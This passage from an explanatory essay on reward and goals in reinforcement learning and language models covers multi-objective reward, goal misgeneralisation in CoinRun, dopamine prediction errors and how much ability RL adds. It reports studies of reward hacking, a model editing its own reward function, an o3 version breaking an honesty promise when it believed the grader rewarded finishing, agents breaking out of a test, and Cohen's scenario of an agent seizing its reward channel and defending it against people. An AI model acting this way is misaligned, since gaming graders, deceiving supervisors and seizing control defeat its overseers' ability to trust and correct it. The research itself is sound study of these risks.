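- counting how many totals reach a required level
- maximising one total while keeping another above a limit

Weighted sums can also rule out sensible compromises. Suppose a self-driving taxi can drive in three ways. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third, a compromise, scores 4 for both. If the two weights add up to 1, at least one of them is a half or more, so one of the first two ways has a weighted sum of at least 5. The compromise always has a weighted sum of 4, so no choice of weights makes it the best.

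A single utility function can still rank the compromise highest if it isn't a weighted sum. If the utility of a trip is the lower of its two scores, the compromise gets 4 and the extremes get 0. This utility satisfies the four axioms, and a taxi that keeps track of both scores could receive it as a reward. The theorem therefore shows only that a Markov reward can't express most combinations of goals without extra information about the past, not that a single number can't express them. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, claims to have disproved Sutton's hypothesis with results of this kind. The results refute a version limited to Markov rewards, but Sutton's wording doesn't include that limit.

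*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reaches a similar view about animals. A fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and the state can include an animal's hunger to reflect that food matters more when it is hungry. But the authors think some drives are hard to express as a single reward because they set a minimum to be met rather than a quantity to maximise.

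Using several rewards can sometimes replace memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the robot with the bell, one reward could count rings and another could count silences. Requiring at least one ring and one silence on every round of the two rooms selects exactly the two acceptable policies.

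Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are stronger than their claim that one number can't be enough. An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, while one that has seen only the combined number may have to learn again. The first agent can also explain which trade-off it made, or ask a person when it meets an unfamiliar one. For example, they imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could shut down the machinery until someone decided what to do.

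They also concede that a single reward could be enough for learning and imitation, and describe evolution as optimising for reproduction alone. Yet evolution produced animals with many separate drives, most of which don't represent reproduction. A system trained with one reward might likewise pursue several goals, so the number of rewards in training doesn't determine how many goals the system has.

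### Incomparable values and lost options

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to the first axiom, completeness. Some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared, and it is hard to say how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A reward function has to give every outcome a number, and so has to rank them all. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend keeping rewards but also considering other ways to describe goals, such as constraints and formulas of logic.

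Gaps in an agent's preferences are not necessarily a defect, because Thornley's rule lets such an agent avoid being exploited, at least under his assumptions. Defenders of reward therefore have a weak reply if they say that an incomplete goal is irrational. More memory would not help a reward function express such a goal, because the designer still has no view about how much justice is worth a given amount of happiness. A reward function would make the agent act on an exchange rate that nobody endorsed. The agent could still behave acceptably, since any choice between incomparable options may be acceptable, but its reward would express a more definite goal than its designer had.

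Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal that a reward signal can't express, which concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Suppose a robot walks through a door and never turns back. If the door locked silently behind it, the robot broke the instruction, but its observations and actions are the same as if the door had stayed unlocked. A preference over the robot's histories of observations and actions can't distinguish the two cases.

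A designer who knows the building can penalise the robot for using doors that lock. Those penalties would be wrong in a building with different locks, so they express the goal for one building only. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to base rewards on information the robot doesn't have, which helps if the designer can check every lock. But someone must still work out what the robot could have done before assigning a reward.

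### Whether reward maximisation is necessary

In a footnote, Bowling and colleagues suggest that maximising reward might be necessary as well as sufficient for AI. They start from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. They reason that if every goal amounts to maximising a reward, a system that could achieve all goals would have to maximise expected reward, at least implicitly.

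The argument assumes that every goal satisfies the axioms, but incomplete goals don't. Even if they all did, the word "implicitly" would make the conclusion much weaker than it sounds, because any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is also optimal for some Markov reward, such as one that is 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise.

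The footnote describes the connection as a reduction, meaning that one could translate the problem the system solves into one of maximising reward. Such a translation would support only reading (a), since the system needn't use it.

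## What reward does inside a learning machine and a brain

A reward function is only one part of a training procedure, even if it expresses a goal perfectly. Whether the trained system pursues reward depends on what the procedure changes inside it. This is easiest to see in a very small example.

### A single update

Suppose an agent can take two actions and stores a score for each, h₁ and h₂. It takes action 1 with probability

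p₁ = e^h₁ / (e^h₁ + e^h₂)

and otherwise takes action 2, with probability p₂. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust such scores after each reward. If the agent takes action 1 and receives a reward r, the scores become

h₁ + α · r · (1 − p₁) and h₂ − α · r · p₂

where α is the step size. With r and α both equal to 1, the new scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of action 1 rises to 0.73. If the agent takes action 1 again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to 0.82. A reward of −1 on the first try would have lowered it to 0.27, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing.

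The agent now contains the scores 0.5 and −0.5, neither of which is a reward. A reward of 10 with a step size of 0.1 would have left the same scores, so nobody could work out the reward from them. The algorithm used the reward to change the parameters, but the policy doesn't need it to choose an action. The update also doesn't depend on rewards that the agent never received. If action 2 would have given a reward of 100, the scores would be the same, and the agent is now less likely to try action 2 and discover that reward.

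A large neural network has billions of parameters where this agent has two, but reward plays the same part in its training. The network may come to represent reward if doing so helps it choose well, but the update doesn't put a reward function in the network. Many algorithms also train a critic, which predicts future reward so that the algorithm can respond to the difference between actual and expected reward. The critic does represent reward, or at least a forecast of it, but engineers can delete it after training without changing the behaviour of the actor, the part that chooses actions.

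### Whether a trained agent would want its reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued from this mechanism in 2022 that a trained agent does not by default try to get reward. A trainer might, for example, press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to it, such as recognising a crisp packet and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason to expect it to press the button itself. Its training strengthened habits of thought about rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to press the button and leave rubbish on the floor.

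Turner argues that training can favour policies that get a lot of reward without producing policies that aim at reward, just as evolution favoured genes that spread without producing people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Training also favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as it favours getting reward.

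Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. An agent that did this would end up taking an intensely rewarding drug if it could find one. But a person can avoid addiction by never trying the drug, and a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a much more alarming conclusion about an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. Such an agent can't tell whether its goal concerns the message it receives or what the message is about. Cohen and Hutter illustrate this in The Decoder with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.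 Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera.

The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the reward becomes 1, the second hypothesis was right, and the agent no longer needs to improve the world. But it does need to stop anyone from taking the paper away, and more resources would always make the paper a little safer. The result is the same as when the cleaning robot covers its lens with a cloth, but this agent gets there by planning and has a reason to defend the arrangement against people.

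The argument has six stated assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about unfamiliar surroundings at least as well as people do.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning more, and to act rationally on that understanding.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the signal itself.
4. Testing that hypothesis against the one its makers intended costs little.
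5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Turner could accept the last three, which concern the agent's opportunities and its strength. He could even accept that the agent would work out where its rewards come from. A monk may believe that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. Turner disagrees with Cohen and his co-authors about the kind of agent the list applies to. They analyse a planner that treats reward as information about its goal, and he denies that training normally produces one.

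Cohen answers that an agent must deliberately pursue reward to perform well. Suppose an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, test ideas about what causes reward, and then do whatever causes it. This amounts to deliberately pursuing reward, whatever the agent's deeper motive. He concedes that an agent trained only on chess could collect its rewards just by trying to win.

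This seems right about the video games, but it isn't enough to support Cohen's conclusion. People who chase points in a new game rarely try to rewrite the console's memory, although many of them could learn how. Cohen expects an agent that has found the strategy useful in one place to use it everywhere, but whether it would depends on how training generalises. He also thinks the comparison with people is misleading, since people are born with drives they did not learn from reward.

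Whether the agent keeps learning also matters. *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning and acting are separate in an agent whose training has a cut-off, because after deployment it only acts. It then receives no reward to interpret or seize. Continual learners, such as people, learn and act at the same time, and Cohen's argument applies to them much more naturally. AIXI would seize its reward because it maximises reward by definition, and neither side disputes this.

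Turner has since withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that an agent would form other values before it knew anything about reward. Language models read about reward during pretraining, so they can already be producing thoughts about their score when reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen those thoughts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that tampers with its reward and reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one.

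### A learned model of reward

Some researchers expect an AGI to pursue a learned model of reward, rather than the reward signal itself or a fixed utility function. A planner has to evaluate futures that haven't happened, so it has not yet received any reward for them. A programmer can write the evaluation by hand for chess, because the rules define a win, but this is much harder for a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. If the function scores camera images, the system gets the best score by pointing its camera at paperclips. If it scores the system's internal model of the world, the programmer must know in advance how that model will represent a paperclip, and the function stops working if the system later reorganises the model.

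The alternative is to let the system learn an evaluation from examples. Such an AGI would only weakly satisfy reading (c), on which a system represents a utility function internally and acts on it. The learned function would contain mistakes and could change with experience, so the system might not maximise any single quantity throughout its lifetime.

A planner also tends to choose plans that its learned model overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the model overrates ten of them. A random choice would be an overrated plan 1% of the time, but a planner that takes the highest-scoring plan will choose one every time. A system can pursue a mistaken function in an orderly way, as AIXI would if its function depended only on the signals from its sensors. This weakens optimists' hope that a system misled by its model's errors would behave too erratically to be dangerous.

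An agent can also have a model of reward without wanting reward. For example, someone who predicts that a sweet will strengthen a bad habit may refuse it for that reason.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

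They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from ordinary failure, in which an agent in a new setting does nothing sensible. Their formal test compares the explanation that an agent is pursuing some reward function with the explanation that it is carrying out a policy with no goal. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if it gets little reward in the new setting and the first explanation still makes its behaviour more probable. The test measures how well a description fits the behaviour, so it supports reading (a) and doesn't show that the network contains a goal of moving right.

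A success rate can easily hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may exist only because the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games:

- An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
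- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent that needed keys to open chests, and got a reward only for chests, learned in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests.

The actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which predicts reward, can even learn different substitutes for the intended goal. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to associate reward with a location.

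More varied training can teach an agent the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. The reward function was the same in all these experiments, but the goal the agent appeared to pursue depended on where the designers put the coin.

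### What survives a second round of training

Developers usually train modern systems in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to an early goal when a later stage rewards another one. They trained 298 agents in one or two stages of 3 million steps each. The agents moved through small mazes and got +1 for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it.

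Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, often including ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. But when the researchers used some of the choices to fit a score to each object, the scores predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

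Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour did. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't have them. A feature that both goals shared became more valuable and reduced how much the agent could learn about the value of new ones.

Brown and Young explain this with a model that has 10 variables, although the networks have 4.8 million parameters. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and each stage of training raises the value of its goal until it reaches a target. In a simplified version, every feature starts at 0, learns equally fast, and the target is 4:

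| Stage | Goal | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 |

At the start of stage 2, the black cross is already worth 2 because the agent values crosses. Training adds only 2 more, split between "black" and "cross". The agent therefore ends up valuing red more than black, even though its latest rewards were all for a black object. If it had trained only on the black cross, black would be worth 2.

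The full model has 57 adjustable settings, including how strongly each feature affects learning. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model.

The experiment used one kind of network, one algorithm and small mazes, with a single training run for each agent, so it can't show how strongly early goals persist in a large language model. But it refutes the rule that an agent's goal is whatever its latest reward function rewards.

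### Models that reason about their graders

Language models can think about reward, unlike CoinRun agents. Companies now train these models on tasks, and a grader, usually an automated program, scores the results. A model can sometimes get a good score without doing the task properly, for example by storing the answers to a known set of tests instead of writing a program that works. Researchers call this reward hacking.

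Turner thinks the name is misleading. A model that stores the answers has found an unintended way to produce a high-scoring result, but it may only have learned to make tests pass and may not be pursuing the score itself. He distinguishes this from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks with increasing opportunities to cheat, then let it edit its own reward function. It edited the function in far fewer than 1% of roughly 33,000 trials.

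To find out whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, one has to change those beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used a training run aimed at ability, without safety training. Their method has three steps:

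1. Generate thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a world where the grader rewards one behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The two preferences must conflict. In preliminary tests, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and told it only that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must want that style too. The researchers also checked the final method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please each time.

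In the most striking test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke it:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the later one. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or leadership also rose on average during training. Preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

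Reward hacking and reward-seeking may also be connected. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 33 percentage points. A version that others had trained to hack rewards shifted by 86 points.

Other models provide further evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the model wrote nothing about grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke out of a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

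These results are the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a model with something close to an internally represented goal of getting reward. The later version of o3 has beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they change what it does. Turner's account of the update is still correct, but he originally expected thoughts about reward to play little part, and that looks doubtful for language models.

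The results don't show that o3 maximises reward. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by degree and only for a particular kind of task, here mostly coding. Their definition also covers a model that seeks the grader's approval as a means to something else. In the promise test, the later version usually gave up finishing the task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it put the grader's approval ahead of the task. But the test didn't measure whether it would also tamper with its reward, as the system in Turner's prediction would. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the earlier version break its promise less often, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. And because the training run left out safety training, the figures aren't for the o3 that the public used.

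### Dopamine and the prediction error

People who think that intelligence consists in maximising reward often point to the brain, where cells that release the chemical dopamine seem to carry out a form of reinforcement learning. The theory uses the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V is the predicted future reward in a given situation and γ is the discount. The error is positive when things turn out better than predicted. The learner then moves V(now) part of the way towards the better estimate.

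Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 follows. With no discount, and a learner that corrects half of each error, the errors are:

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Prediction after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Next trial, without juice | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

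In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that recordings from monkeys fit this pattern. Dopamine cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the cells fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice didn't come when it was due, their firing dropped below its normal rate at that moment.

Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) suggested that the brain may predict a whole distribution of rewards and not only the average, an idea AI researchers had already tried in machines. If a cell gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones, its prediction will be higher than the average reward. For a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the prediction settles at 0.75, where the two kinds of error balance. A cell with the opposite weights settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.6 then produces a negative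 error in the first cell and a positive error in the second. Recordings from mice showed this kind of variety, and the researchers could partly reconstruct the range of possible rewards from the cells' responses.

Other findings fit the standard theory less well. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) gave mice sweet drops at random times, with no signal beforehand. The dopamine response to a drop grew with experience, whereas the standard theory predicts that it should start high and then stay there or fall as the mice come to expect drops in that place. The researchers propose that dopamine helps animals work out, after a reward, which earlier events probably caused it. If a bell precedes nine rewards in ten but is rare at other times, it probably has something to do with the reward.

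That interpretation is disputed. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between trials and found that the dopamine response to the usual signal weakened only if the extra rewards came without a signal of their own. Jeong's model did not predict this, but a temporal-difference model did when it properly represented the time between trials. The older theory is flexible enough to accommodate such results, which also makes it harder to test.

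Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that tracks actions rather than reward. Mice had to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In one region, the tail of the striatum, dopamine tracked an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse took and how strongly it was expected to take it. If a mouse that goes left half the time goes left, the error is 0.5, but once it goes left 90% of the time, the error is only 0.1. The signal strengthens whatever the animal has been doing in a situation, whether or not that was rewarded. It resembles the factor 1 − p₁ in the policy-gradient update with the reward removed. By itself it could not teach a mouse which action leads to reward, but together with the ordinary reward signal it turned successful choices into stable habits.

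### Whether natural intelligence maximises reward

The dopamine evidence mainly supports a version of reading (b), that something like reward helps to train animals. The prediction error is a poor candidate for what animals are trying to get, because it falls to zero when a reward arrives exactly as expected, yet a thirsty monkey still drinks the juice. The predictions are a better candidate, since an animal that compares them before acting is using something like a learned value function. But Greenstreet's mice also had a mechanism that repeats past actions regardless of their value, and many behaviours, such as a newborn's sucking, don't have to be learned through reward.

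Evolution favoured reproduction, but animals pursue other things, such as food, and this difference may even have helped them. An animal would probably starve if it had to work out how each meal would affect its number of grandchildren. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner with limited experience or computing power can do better on the true objective by training on an easier substitute.

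The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a current into parts of their brains. Some pressed it more than a thousand times an hour. Addictive drugs have a comparable effect on people. These cases show that a brain can come to seek the source of its own training signal. But the rats became devoted to the lever only after they had pressed it and felt the result, so a habit strengthened by each press could explain much of their behaviour without any plan to maximise reward.

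## General ability learned by predicting text

Language models acquire a great deal of ability during pretraining, when they learn only to predict text, before any training with rewards. This makes them the best available test of whether general ability requires a reward.

### The next-token loss

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a document, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then looks up the token that actually came next and computes

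loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. After each batch of text, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual tokens slightly more probable.

Overconfidence is expensive. Suppose that after a certain phrase, people write "tea" three times out of four and "coffee" otherwise. The average loss depends on the model's forecast:

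| Probability given to "tea" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 99% | 1.67 bits |

A text predictor achieves the lowest average loss by matching the true frequencies in human writing. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce everything people write, including their mistakes, in the same proportions.

Predicting text well takes many kinds of knowledge. If a model can only narrow the number after "37 × 43 =" to 1,000 equally likely answers, its prediction error is about 10 bits. The error is close to zero if the model can multiply. Understanding the story or the code likewise helps a model predict the last chapter of a detective story or the next line of a computer program. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained only to predict text, but with a few examples in its prompt it could translate between languages and could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

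### Why a low loss need not be the model's goal

People have already written the text used in pretraining, so the model's predictions don't affect which token comes next. A system that acted to reduce its future loss would steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, such as endless repetition. Pretraining doesn't favour this behaviour, because it could never have lowered the loss. Language models sometimes get stuck in loops, but a simpler explanation than steering is that repeated text makes further repetition more probable.

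Using the finished model doesn't require computing the loss. Software typically picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The pretraining update has the same form as a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for every token, but the tokens come from a different source. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) explain in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that pretraining uses a fixed set of text written by people, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns from text it produced itself.

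One could still call the negative of the loss a reward, and then reading (b), that the makers trained the system with a reward, would be true of every language model. But this "reward" would depend only on the current forecast, and no forecast would change what happened next, so an agent would have nothing to plan. Training a system to improve a number is therefore not enough to make it fit the theorists' picture of an agent choosing between futures.

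A pretrained network may still contain goals of some kind. It can predict a chess player's moves or a swindler's letters better if it represents what that person wants.

### Simulators and characters

The pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea in "Simulators" (2022), which compares a pretrained model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things governed by those laws. The laws of physics apply equally to a fox and the rabbit it chases. Similarly, a model could produce a character who schemes to win an election without itself preferring that anyone win. On this account, a system trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goal.

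Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offered a related account in "Role play with large language models" (2023), using the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. A person would choose one object at the start. But if the user asks the chatbot to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. On their account, the chatbot could still play any of many characters, each with a different object in mind.

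If these accounts are right, a goal may belong to a character and disappear when the prompt changes. Reading (c), that the system represents a utility function and acts on it, could then be true of a character during one conversation but false of the model as a whole. This isn't very reassuring about safety, because a character with access to email or a bank account can still do real damage.

Both accounts fit purely pretrained models best. Later training makes some characters much more probable than others. A tendency can persist across many tasks, as it did in the version of o3 that shifted its behaviour towards whatever it believed the grader rewarded.

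### The later stages of training

A model trained only to predict text is often unhelpful. It might continue a question with more questions, and if a chess game begins with bad moves, it should predict more bad moves. Developers therefore usually train it further on examples of good answers, using the same loss, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Some first train it on more specialised text, in a stage called mid-training.

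Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next in the classic recipe. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means that people prefer A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes answers, and training makes those with high scores more probable. A penalty, with a weight β, discourages it from moving far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result of this stage gives each answer a probability proportional to

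(its earlier probability) × e^(r/β)

Suppose the earlier model gave answer A 1% of the time and answer B 99% of the time, A scores two points higher, and β is 0.5. The ideal new model gives A only about 36% of the time, so even a perfect optimiser would usually give the lower-scoring answer. An answer that had zero probability in the earlier model would also have zero probability in the new one.

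For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the human judges with a program that checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One popular algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

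### How much ability each stage supplies

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model before and after training on human feedback. Across a set of exams, the average score on multiple-choice questions was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Human feedback made the model much easier to use, but its knowledge came from earlier training.

Training with checked answers can raise scores much more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this training alone raised a pretrained model's success rate on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to more than 70%. Researchers disagree about whether such gains are new abilities or more reliable use of old ones.

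Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that they are mostly the second. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256. An invented example with two problems shows how the measure can rise for one value of k and fall for another:

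| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest elementary problems it had solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

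They also measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits per token. A loss of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The trained model's solutions had a low perplexity for the original model, so the original could easily have written them. This test covered only two problems, but *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports similar evidence from 29 elementary problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

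One reply is that the average hides real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a problem with a success rate of 1 in 8 already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on it can't raise that figure, but can make the model's answers less varied, so that it fails other problems. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

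A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of 1 in 500, it would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. The improved training method that Chen and colleagues propose does more to keep a model from losing abilities than to add new ones. With 256 attempts per problem, its results are within half a percentage point of the original model's on three of their four tests. On the fourth, a competition with 30 problems, it raises the number solved from 16 to 19.

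Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits, showing it some digits far more often than others, and then trained it with rewards. Concentrating on the rare digits initially widened the range it could recognise, but the range later shrank as it forgot the common ones.

Bansal and colleagues blame supervised fine-tuning for the narrowing. They applied reinforcement learning to copies of a billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining. With the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised success at elementary mathematics from about 2% to 18% in the runs that worked, and also raised pass@32. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because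 Yue and colleagues also skipped it in their mathematics tests and still found narrowing. The original model may also need more than 32 attempts to overtake the one trained with reinforcement learning.

The difficulty of the training problems seems to matter more. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) built artificial arithmetic problems so that they knew exactly what their small models had seen. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on those. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. Reinforcement learning could also carry a skill over to a new kind of story if at least 1% of the pretraining data was of that kind,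 but not if 0.1% or less was.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) claims that reinforcement learning (RL) adds abilities when a model uses tools. On 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the first, the RL-trained model solved five that the original had failed in all 64 attempts and lost one that the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics, which this training did not cover, the model gained three problems and lost three, which shows how much the results can vary without any real change in ability. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence, because the RL-trained model solved nine questions that a model fine-tuned on expert searches could not, and failed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

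Overall, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues on problems like those in pretraining, and their critics on problems slightly beyond it. Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show how far frontier models, which are much larger, have gone beyond their pretraining.

Making a model more reliable can also give it what is in practice a new ability. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises that chance to 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. The model could already do each step before this training, but it would almost never have completed the task in 256 attempts.

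### Prediction as compression

Genewein and colleagues make the most ambitious case for pretraining. A program can use a model's predictions to compress a document to about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so better predictions allow more compression. For example, a thousand tokens with an average loss of 2 bits each would take up about 250 bytes, not counting the model itself.

Solomonoff's method is also the theoretical ideal for compression, so Genewein and colleagues see pretraining as an approximation of AIXI's predictive part. They expect the approximation to improve with size.

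They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and say that present models are weak at learning after training, very long tasks and robust planning. Their recipe gives a reason to expect a great deal from prediction, but it also includes planning, so it isn't a claim that prediction alone would be enough.

### Sutton and Silver on goals and experience

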